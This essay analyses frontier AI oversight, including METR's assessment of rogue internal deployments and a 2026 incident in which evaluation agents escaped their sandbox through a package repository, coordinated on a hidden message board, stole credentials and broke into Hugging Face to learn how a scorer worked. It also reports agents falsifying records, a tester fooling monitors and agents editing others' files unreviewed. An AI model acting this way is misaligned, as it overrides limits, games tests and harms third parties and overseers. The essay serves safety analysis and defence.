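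Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists Illinois's penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's penalties are the same. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.015% for one with $20 billion in revenue. Bad publicity from a failed audit may well matter more to these companies than the fines.

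*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) found limited optimism among 24 US specialists who evaluated 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The specialists answered in January and February 2025, before the state laws existed and before the 2026 intrusions.

### What developers' own frameworks measure

The state laws largely require what was already industry practice, so developers' frameworks have the same emphasis. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, explains that a typical framework covers a few severe and irreversible risks and sets thresholds at which the developer may pause deployment or further development until it has sufficient safeguards.

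Most of these thresholds are about capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The comparison is undated, and some policies have since changed, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's on autonomous replication. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covers abilities that could help a system undermine human control, although its threshold for AI research is partly about outcomes.

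Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* instead sets thresholds that Meta calls "outcomes-led", and defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas, one of which is loss of control. These thresholds could take more account of access, since whether a model can bring about an outcome depends on what it can reach. But a developer still has to predict the outcome, and will probably rely on capability tests to do so.

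Access appears in these frameworks mainly as a safeguard. METR found provisions on weight security in 11 policies, for example. A capability threshold applies to a model regardless of the access it has in each deployment. The same model may write posts for a bakery and edit training code at an AI developer, and the threshold is the same in both cases. The PocketOS agent didn't need any dangerous capability to delete a database, so a framework that restricted access only above a threshold would not have covered it.

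### Usefulness and competition

People deploy agents for what they can do, and every restriction takes away some of that. A company that makes its agent wait for approval may lose customers to one that doesn't. Stix and colleagues regard this tradeoff as one of the two main long-term problems with their framework. They expect the competitive pressure to be worst where firms or governments believe the winner will take everything, and they doubt that limits on access can hold indefinitely.

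The usual reply is that controls can be stricter where a failure would do more harm. Suppose that having a second engineer approve an agent's code changes before they reach live servers costs $10,000 a year in staff time and removes a 1% yearly chance of a serious failure. The control pays for itself if the failure would cost more than $1 million. At an AI developer where the agent edits training code, a failure might cost $50 million, so the approval step saves an expected $500,000 a year. At a hotel-booking company, a failure might cost $300,000, so the expected saving is only $3,000. The hotel company could reasonably skip the step to avoid slowing its agent down.

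These invented figures count only the hotel company's own losses. If the same failure also cost its customers and other businesses $2 million, the approval step would prevent $23,000 of expected harm a year, more than twice its cost. The company would still save $7,000 a year by dropping the step, and so would its competitors. A firm that ignores losses to others will underestimate the stakes, even if it estimates its own losses carefully and honestly. Someone outside the product team should at least decide which deployments count as high-stakes.

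For most deployments the reply is good enough, because much of the access agents have is useless to them, such as the PocketOS token's power to delete storage. Removing such access takes some administrative effort but doesn't stop agents from doing anything useful.

The reply is much weaker for AI research and military operations. Both are on Stix and colleagues' list of high-stakes contexts, so they need the tightest limits, but they are also where broad access is most valuable and rivals are hardest to ignore. Developers sometimes accept restrictions there. For example, OpenAI suspended its long-horizon model, and Anthropic sealed its cyber evaluations. But both acted after something had gone wrong, which suggests that the pressure to loosen restrictions returns as memory of an incident fades.

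A limit that applies to every competitor would remove much of that pressure, because no developer would fall behind by complying. Legislators could start by making each large developer keep an inventory of what its internal agents can access and justify the riskiest entries. Illinois will have auditors from 2028 who could check these inventories. Such a rule would not cover developers in other countries or anyone running a model with public weights.

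## Two tests from 2026: an assessment of four companies and the Hugging Face intrusion

Developers' safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. In a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR also looked at what agents could do inside those companies without being caught or stopped. Less than two months after METR published its findings, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Analysts can use the intrusion to check both METR's findings and the list of enablers, although nobody planned it as a test.

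### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether the companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, and how well that deployment would survive attempts to find and stop it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the full text of their reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them.

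METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It assessed means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

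The evidence on motive came from public reports, incidents companies had disclosed privately, and METR's own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Opportunity depended mainly on monitoring. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors there with modest effort. But the most advanced models have to reason in plain language to do hard tasks, and a monitor can read that reasoning. If Anthropic's monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR therefore thinks current models could do the same only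 with great difficulty.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* leaves out the word "plausibly", which makes the conclusion sound more certain than it is.

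An agent inside an AI company may already have servers, credentials and a network connection, so it can start easily. But the company can take all of these away, so METR's reassurance about large deployments holds only if somebody notices the problem.

### What the companies could withhold

METR needed each company's approval to publish anything that was not already public, and a company could ask METR to anonymize or omit details. METR says it marked every removal of information it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It did not mark other removals, which include some interesting supporting details. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as notice.

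A company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before approving its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR also acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that this affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. So the report is little help in identifying which of the four has the weakest monitoring. It also covers only one month, and it uses the word "plausibly" rather than giving a probability.

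These limits matter more for the claim that the companies could shut down a large rogue deployment, because it depends more on what they chose to tell METR about their own defences. The companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily their agents could start a rogue deployment.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of the intrusion. On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The study draws on six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

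OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capture-the-flag benchmark in which a model must use one specified flaw in a program to reach hidden data, called the flag. As in the AISI test, the cyber classifiers were off. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package repository, which fetched files from outside.

In May, agents in training runs had already begun leaving notes for one another in the repository, and by 26 May they had used it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. They used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a new repository and resumed its evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

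On 8 July, agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt repository. Two days later, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and ran their first command there. In less than 13 hours, they went from one worker (a unit of software that processes datasets) to administrative access across several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

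Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and found no evidence of tampering with public models. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds, counting only those that Hugging Face could recover.

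### The intrusion, enabler by enabler

| Enabler | What OpenAI granted | What the agents obtained | Control that should have prevented it | When staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Packages from an internal repository, but no direct internet access | The open internet, in May and again from 8 July | A repository filled in advance that could not fetch files on request | An OpenAI team saw some access around 26 May, and responders found the July access after 19 July |
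| Credentials | A shared login to the repository, until early July | Administrator rights over the repository, Hugging Face users' tokens and its production credentials | Separate, narrow logins at OpenAI, and fewer secrets within reach of Hugging Face's workers | 5 July at OpenAI, and by 13 July at Hugging Face |
| Autonomous execution | Tens of thousands of agents, many running for days | Projects that continued after individual agents had stopped | A monitor that pauses agents when they leave their task | 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue |
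| Compute | A sandbox for each agent | A customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal, and 41 Hugging Face workers | A login for the customer's application, and stronger isolation at Hugging Face | By 13 July at Hugging Face, which alerted Modal |
| Money | None reported | None reported | None needed | – |
| Communication | No channel between separate runs | A message board that about 1,200 agents used | A separate or read-only repository for each run | Around 26 May and on 27 June, but senior responders did not yet see its importance |

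The original list of five enablers does not include communication. Money is on the list, but the agents did not need it because they used other people's computers. OpenAI's report does not describe any agent copying its model weights. Spending caps and weight security would have made no difference here, although both matter in other scenarios.

Three of the rows involve the package repository, which gave the agents a route to the internet, credentials to exploit and a place to leave messages. OpenAI could have eliminated all three by copying the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand and removing the repository. It removed the repository from this research environment after discovering the intrusion.

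On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board and a route into other systems, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. In terms of the stopping formula, OpenAI had detected the problem by 27 June but took another 22 days to decide to stop the evaluations for good.

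OpenAI took much longer to detect the July intrusion than to respond to it. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, nearly eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's systems. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, so detection accounted for about 97% of the delay. Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

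Part of the attack ended before either company stopped it. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

### Communication between agents

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes used the same repository. Any agent with permission to install packages could leave notes there and read other agents' notes, without needing administrator rights.

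Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files as of 13 July. About 700 agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

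Sharing discoveries can greatly increase what a group achieves. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-billion chance of making all three. Even with 1,200 such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about one in a million.

If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery. The chance that at least one agent makes a particular discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%. These figures are invented and assume independent attempts. Agents that run on the same model will often fail at the same things, so the real advantage is probably smaller, but an estimate based on a single agent can still be far too low.

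Communication also weakened the limits on individual agents, so a cap on each agent's running time would not have limited the project as a whole. The agent that started the main board was running out of budget, so it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and much more budget left. The second agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others.

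Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. For example, an agent near the end of its budget could arrange for information about the scoring program to reach the board after it submitted its answer. The agent would gain nothing from this, because OpenAI shut each agent down after submission.

The agents' discoveries also remained usable after the agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator rights. Responders therefore have to clear everything that agents could write to, as well as stop the agents. OpenAI had wiped the earlier message board on 6 July, but it had already trained the research model while agents could use that board. OpenAI thinks this helped the model come up with the idea again.

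The obvious control is to give each run separate storage and delete it afterwards. If agents must share a service, the company can make it read-only, though its logs or error messages may still reveal what other agents are doing. The company can also look for unexpected writing in shared storage and pause every agent that has read a suspicious message, including those that did not reply.

Banning all communication would make some agents much less useful, since OpenAI trains models to divide work among themselves. A single monitored channel may be a reasonable compromise, but agents may not keep to it. OpenAI believes that training with its official collaboration tool taught the model to look for unofficial ways to collaborate. The agents also exchanged files through Hugging Face and another outside service, so closing the main board would not have stopped them from communicating. In the AISI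 test, agents used GitHub in a similar way.

### What the agents were trying to do

In July, most people thought the agents had gone to Hugging Face to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported this at the time, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents as trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues, however, concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

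OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But reading the ExploitGym paper had led them to think that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would show them how to get past this check.

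OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed without attacking Hugging Face. They attacked because of a mistaken belief about their test, which a review of their capabilities and access could not have revealed.

The two accounts of the motive overlap. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' work. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for roughly 60%, and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail. On either account, the agents wanted to pass their test, which fits METR's earlier finding that agents overreach to complete hard tasks.

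The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, and questions about its safeguards were out of scope. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified records of actions, though every case the investigators found was a small test.

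METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong wanted to go further and legally require the kind of independence that US transport accident investigators have. That independence would be most useful for questions that OpenAI left out of scope, such as why staff let the June run continue.

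### Whether the list would have predicted it

An analyst reviewing the ExploitGym setup in late June with the original list of five enablers would have counted the repository as network access, because it fetched files from outside. The shared login and the long unattended runs would also have been a concern, particularly in a hacking test with the classifiers off. The analyst could reasonably have warned that an agent might get onto the internet and attack somebody else's system.

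This would have taken little foresight, since agents had already reached the internet in May and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. The analyst could not have known that Hugging Face would be the victim in July, but closing the connection would have protected every possible victim.

The analyst would probably have missed the scale of the attack. The original list covers what one agent has, so the analyst might have reviewed one sandbox and assumed that the tens of thousands of others added only more separate attempts. The list was missing communication between agents, which is an enabler like the others because a scenario that depends on hundreds of agents combining their work cannot happen without it.

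To find it, the analyst would have had to ask what one agent can write that another can read. This includes shared storage, package caches, logs and accounts, as well as public websites if the agents can reach the internet. The advice to treat agents that can pass work to each other as a single agent still applies, even though nobody intended to connect these agents.

The impossible tasks would also have been easy to miss. They gave the agents a reason to search for another way to pass, which makes them closer to what Stix and colleagues call a catalyst. They were not an enabler, because the agents could have carried out an attack without them. OpenAI could have removed tasks that no model had solved, or let agents report a task as impossible without losing marks.

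METR's assessment was a fairly good prediction. Once OpenAI treated the problem as a priority, the agents could not keep their access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, although it found one more version on 29 July.

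But METR had asked how agents would fare against an active investigation, and nobody was investigating for most of the attack. The research model may also have been more capable than the models METR assessed. Cotra, who helped lead both the assessment and the July investigation, calls the incident "absolutely wild" in a post on Planned Obsolescence, which suggests that even well-informed analysts could have underestimated it.

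### A failure of containment or of the agents

People who blame containment can point to the many chances OpenAI had to prevent the attack. A sandbox for hacking tests should contain the agent whatever it tries, and OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over the repository. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, puts more weight on monitoring and governance. The decision to let the June run continue supports that reading, since stopping it required no new technology.

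Other people think the agents' readiness to exceed their task was the main fault. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The failed repair in early July supports this view, because OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about and persistent agents soon found another.

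The transcripts also contain plenty of evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part, while another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials.

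OpenAI found that training had encouraged this readiness. When a tool was missing or broken, the research model sometimes searched its surroundings for another way to finish, and training rewarded it when it succeeded. This probing became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the model. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which may be right, but the agents still entered the company's systems.

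After the incident, OpenAI tested how instructions and the software around the model affect this behaviour. With the setup it uses for its public products, the tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. If a hundredfold reduction applied equally to all 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and even one could post a stolen credential where others can find it.

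OpenAI has tightened containment by narrowing outbound connections and requiring risky code to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls. It is extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to more training and evaluation runs, and plans to train agents more on how to treat messages from other agents. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives.

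OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because many agents described their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An alert would also not have helped if staff had repeated their mistake of 27 June and let the run continue. OpenAI now addresses that mistake directly by expecting staff to pause an activity after one of the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

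Inadequate containment is the more convincing explanation for this incident. The attack needed both an open route and agents willing to use it, and OpenAI could have closed the route sooner. It could have stopped the June run or kept the evaluations off until it had removed the repository. Training agents to respect their limits takes longer, and nobody can yet confirm that it will work in every situation.

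The agents' readiness matters more outside a sealed test, where operators often cannot close every route and have to rely partly on the agent staying within its task when it gets stuck.

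## Risks that arise from interactions between parts

Analysts could identify what failed in the July 2026 intrusion, including the package repository and the decision to let the June run continue. But engineers in systems safety, the study of accidents in complex systems, point out that serious harm can also happen when every part works as specified. If this applies to AI agents, even a careful list of enablers and the ways their controls fail will be incomplete.

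### When nothing has failed

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which used engines to slow its descent and had to switch them off on landing. When its legs unfolded on the way down, sensors in them briefly sent a signal, as expected. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) adds that the craft hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour, although every component had performed as designed.

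The mistake was in how the parts fitted together, although a critic could call the missing requirement to ignore that signal a failed part. Tests of the legs, the sensors and the engines would not have found the mistake, and the software would have passed a test against its own specification.

Leveson and Thomas argue that studying parts separately works only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. The parts also must not form feedback loops, and analysts must be able to understand the interactions two parts at a time.

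The company with the coding agent may not meet any of these conditions. Its reviewers may read code less carefully because they know a monitor is also checking it. The agent may behave differently when it can exchange messages with other agents. The code it writes also becomes part of what it later reads, which creates a feedback loop.

### Controllers, actions and feedback

Where a fault tree traces events, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) asks who keeps the system within safe limits, what they can do and what information they get. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

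1. Decide which losses to prevent, and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
3. Work out how each action could be unsafe.
4. Find out why someone might take an unsafe action, or why a safe one might not work.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, counts people, teams, computer programs and AI agents as controllers. The engineer controls the coding agent, which controls the code.

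The third step uses four prompts to identify ways an action can go wrong. If the action is withdrawing the agent's cloud key, the engineer might fail to withdraw it when necessary, or withdraw it needlessly and leave rented servers running with nobody to shut them down. The engineer might also withdraw it too late or give it back too soon.

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison they know of, it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Independent comparisons would be more convincing. A fault tree can also include an event such as "the warning came too late", but the analyst has to think of it, whereas STPA prompts the analyst to look for late warnings at every control.

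### A correction that comes too late

Suppose the company divides its code checks. A reviewer confirms that each change matches the agent's explanation, and a monitor looks for security problems. The monitor reads the agent's whole session after it ends and reports within 30 minutes. In one session, the agent fixes a bug but also switches off a login check that was getting in its way.

| Time | Event |
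|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent submits the change with an explanation of the bug fix |
| 14:10 | The reviewer confirms that the fix works and approves it |
| 14:15 | The change goes live |
| 14:20 | The agent's session ends |
| 14:50 | The monitor reports the missing login check |
| 15:00 | The reviewer reverses the change |

The reviewer and the monitor both worked as intended, yet the login check was off for 45 minutes. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because this one caught the problem. Halving the monitor's delay would have reduced the time the check was off to 30 minutes. Holding the change until the monitor's report arrived would have kept the check on, but doing this for every change would delay each one by about 40 minutes. The company could limit the wait to changes that affect logins, permissions or the build server.

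The late correction can also cause new problems. If the agent completed four more tasks between 14:15 and 15:00, and all of them relied on the changed code, reversing only the first change could break all four. Carlucci and colleagues include in their analysis both harmful output that automated systems pick up before anyone can stop it and corrections that make the damage worse.

### What the public documents leave out

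Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar situation, a coding agent working inside a generic AI company. No developer publishes a full account of who controls what, so they wrote one from existing laws and the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then applied three methods to this account.

The first, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), checks whether a planned control structure is complete and consistent. The researchers identified 15 controllers. Six were people or teams, and the rest were AI monitors or other automated systems. Across 21 control relationships, they found about 50 points where the published plan was incomplete or inconsistent.

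The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail, but are much less specific about who is in charge of them. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's use
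- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

A similar gap affects the sandbox and the list of commands an agent may run without approval. The documents describe how these enforce the rules, but not who writes the rules or removes outdated exceptions.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, while nobody has a matching power to reduce its use. Their table weakens this point slightly, because it gives the same officer a general power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But it lists nobody who can pause a running model if confidence in it drops.

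These findings concern what companies have disclosed, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned all these jobs without publishing the names. Still, OpenAI's decision not to stop the June run is a reason to take the missing pause authority seriously.

The second method, STPA, used a control structure with only three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent. The researchers listed eight hazards and examined one in detail, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual abilities or autonomy. In one scenario, the safety team shuts the agent down too late because the team's decision procedure is slow or the warning is delayed.

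They used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, checked them, and had another instance of the model group them into roughly 30 types. Several would be easy to miss in a list of access rights. In one, an engineer withdraws a permission, but the agent keeps using a credential that the system issued earlier. In another, a false alarm annoys staff so much that they hesitate to order the next shutdown.

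### How ordinary practice weakens safeguards

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), covers cases where controls work as designed but everyday habits gradually weaken them. Analysts map the activities that keep a system running, then ask what happens when several vary within their normal range at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues mapped six activities, including writing code with the agent, merging changes, monitoring sessions and setting policies, and found four patterns.

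In the first, several controls drift in the same direction. Staff add permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is sensible, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster. Suppose four safeguards each miss 10% of problems, so that one in 10,000 gets past all four. If each starts missing 20%, about one in 625 gets through, 16 times as many. (This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic if they weaken for the same reason.)

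The second pattern occurs suddenly, when the company switches to a new model but its monitoring rules still suit the old one. In the third, people gradually come to judge the agent's work against code and tests it wrote earlier. If the agent habitually overlooks one kind of error, its tests probably won't detect it.

The last pattern affects even careful reviewers. They read the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, so they tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. The company could have some reviewers read the code first and see whether they find more problems than the others.

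FRAM normally relies on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go. They haven't shown that any of these patterns occurs at an AI company. A developer could check by tracking how long staff take to act on alerts, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are in force and how old they are. Because such figures could help an attacker, the researchers suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data only to a designated auditor.

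### Where a control loop can break

Barrett and colleagues (December 2025) went through the parts of a control loop one at a time to build a general catalogue of what can go wrong when people control a system that contains an AI.

| Part of the loop | How control can fail | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | The rules are missing, inadequate, too slow or relaxed too soon | Staff drop an approval step after three quiet months |
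| The controller's understanding of the AI | People misjudge its goals, abilities or response to new conditions | Engineers set limits with last year's model in mind |
| The AI and the process around it | The AI does not carry out an instruction | The agent finishes a task after an order to stop |
| The means of acting | The instruction arrives late, or the AI rejects it as coming from an impostor | A stop order gets stuck in a queue |
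| The feedback | Information is missing, late or wrong | The monitor reports after the change is live |

An operator can use the catalogue to look for the causes of a failure it fears, while a policymaker can start with a property of AI, such as deception, and trace its effects.

Some of the causes do not belong on a list of enablers. One is that people overestimate an AI and rely on it for work it cannot do, in which case the problem is a capability the AI lacks.

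Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of the agent's work, but they might miscalculate its error rate or add a search term that unexpectedly makes it worse at detecting other threats. A bomb could then go off even though the agent never exceeded its access.

The catalogue covers only one simple kind of loop, in which people control a system that is already operating. Barrett and colleagues exclude interactions between several agents from the catalogue and do not claim that it is complete.

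### Losing control without a decisive grant

Loss of control can also build up slowly, as the coding agent's access did between March and June. Barrett and colleagues warn that after such an accident, investigators tend to fix whatever triggered it. If the company only cancelled the cloud key, for example, weekend work would still go unreviewed. They recommend regular audits of the controls and a formal check before each change.

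An absence of accidents can make the problem worse, because people take it as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. If a safeguard prevents one serious accident every ten years on average, a company that removes it still has about an 82% chance (e^−0.2) of having no such accident in the next two years. Two years without an accident are therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't need the safeguard.

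People may also become unwilling to use a control that still works. Suppose a company lets its agent write all the tests, then most of the code, and stops replacing the engineers who leave. After two years, the engineer on call can still switch the agent off, but nobody can release software without it. A list of enablers would show the same access as before, even though withdrawing it would now be more disruptive. Barrett and colleagues include this dependence among their causes of failure. The company could measure it by working without the agent for a few days each year.

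Interactions between parts could also create risks for a whole society. Barrett and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as society comes to depend on AI. No single company's inventory would reveal this, because each company could reasonably conclude that its own agents were under control.

### Groups of agents

A test of one agent can miss what happens when several work together. In October 2026, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein's *The Helpful Agent Problem* reported an experiment in which every agent stayed within its permissions. Two agents worked on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each could edit only its own files and had to ask a reviewer for any other change. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer was unavailable for the remaining ten.

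One agent's tasks required changes to a second agent's files. Across 400 runs with four models, the second agent made such changes without review in 58.8% of runs, even though nobody had told it to help and it gained nothing by helping. In some tasks, the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team, but a safe alternative existed. In those tasks, 43.7% of the favours broke the service.

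The agents that did the favours passed 98.2% of their own tasks, so anyone who scored them separately would have thought they were doing very well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke the absent team's service in at most 1.4% of its favours on these tasks, while the other three models did so in 25% to 75% of theirs.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried several remedies on one model, GPT-6 Luna. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours only from 86% of tasks to 61%, because the second agent still saw the requests in a shared channel and acted on them. Removing the channel reduced favours to 20%, and telling agents to edit only what their own tasks required eliminated favours. In separate runs, showing agents which earlier edits had broken something reduced the share of harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, while the agents continued to help each other.

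The rule that eliminated favours is a form of least privilege. An inventory would list the second agent's ability to edit its own files, which would look harmless. If the server had limited that agent's rights to the files its current task required, the agent could not have done the favour. A control on one agent can therefore prevent harm that arises between two, provided someone has thought about the interaction. The drawback is that the first agent can rarely finish its work until the reviewer returns.

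These rates are for pairs of agents running on the same model while nobody is available to review changes. They are not estimates for ordinary work, but gaps in review do occur when reviewers go home or review systems break down.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in social dilemmas, games in which selfish choices benefit each player but leave the group worse off. When strategies could spread through a population, larger groups tended to settle on selfish ones. The models wrote their strategies in advance instead of deciding each move, so the result may not apply to agents that use tools and talk to one another.

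*Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes toxic agreement, in which agents copy and intensify each other's harmful statements. It argues that tests of single agents cannot predict group failures. This may often be true, but developers can sometimes find these failures without a large simulation, as Choudhury and colleagues did with two agents and an absent reviewer.

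### Starting from a list of enablers

Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts applying the systems methods to the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards, which seriously limits these methods. The company could have two people draw the structure separately, then discuss any control that appears in only one drawing.

The methods also don't produce probabilities. They can identify a slow monitor and an old permission as problems, but they can't show which to fix first, so a fault tree is still useful for comparing measures against a known threat. The methods can produce too much material. Leveson and Thomas say STPA costs less than older methods, but 250 scenarios for three controllers is a lot to read. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the controls.

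The company's inventory of its agents' access is a good starting point because it can provide evidence about most of Carlucci and colleagues' eight hazards.

| Hazard | What the inventory can contribute |
|---|---|
| The agent has more permissions than its task needs | The task and the permissions, so staff can compare them |
| Its work goes live without an effective independent check | Which agents can change live systems |
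| Only automated tools filter what human overseers see | Nothing, because the company has to map its monitoring separately |
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | The model version, its limits and the date of the last review |
| The task is beyond what the company has validated | The agent's stated purpose |
| The agent acts faster than overseers can respond | Its action limits, but not the staff's response times |
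| The model influences its own tests, monitoring or training data | Whether it can write to any of them |
| Other work depends on the agent, so nobody can safely stop it | Which agents exchange work with it, but not which people rely on it |

The company can then turn each entry into a control loop. For the cloud key, it would record who can grant the key, who can withdraw it, how that person would learn of misuse, and how long each step takes. If three managers can grant the key but only one engineer can withdraw it, the company has the same imbalance that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public documents.

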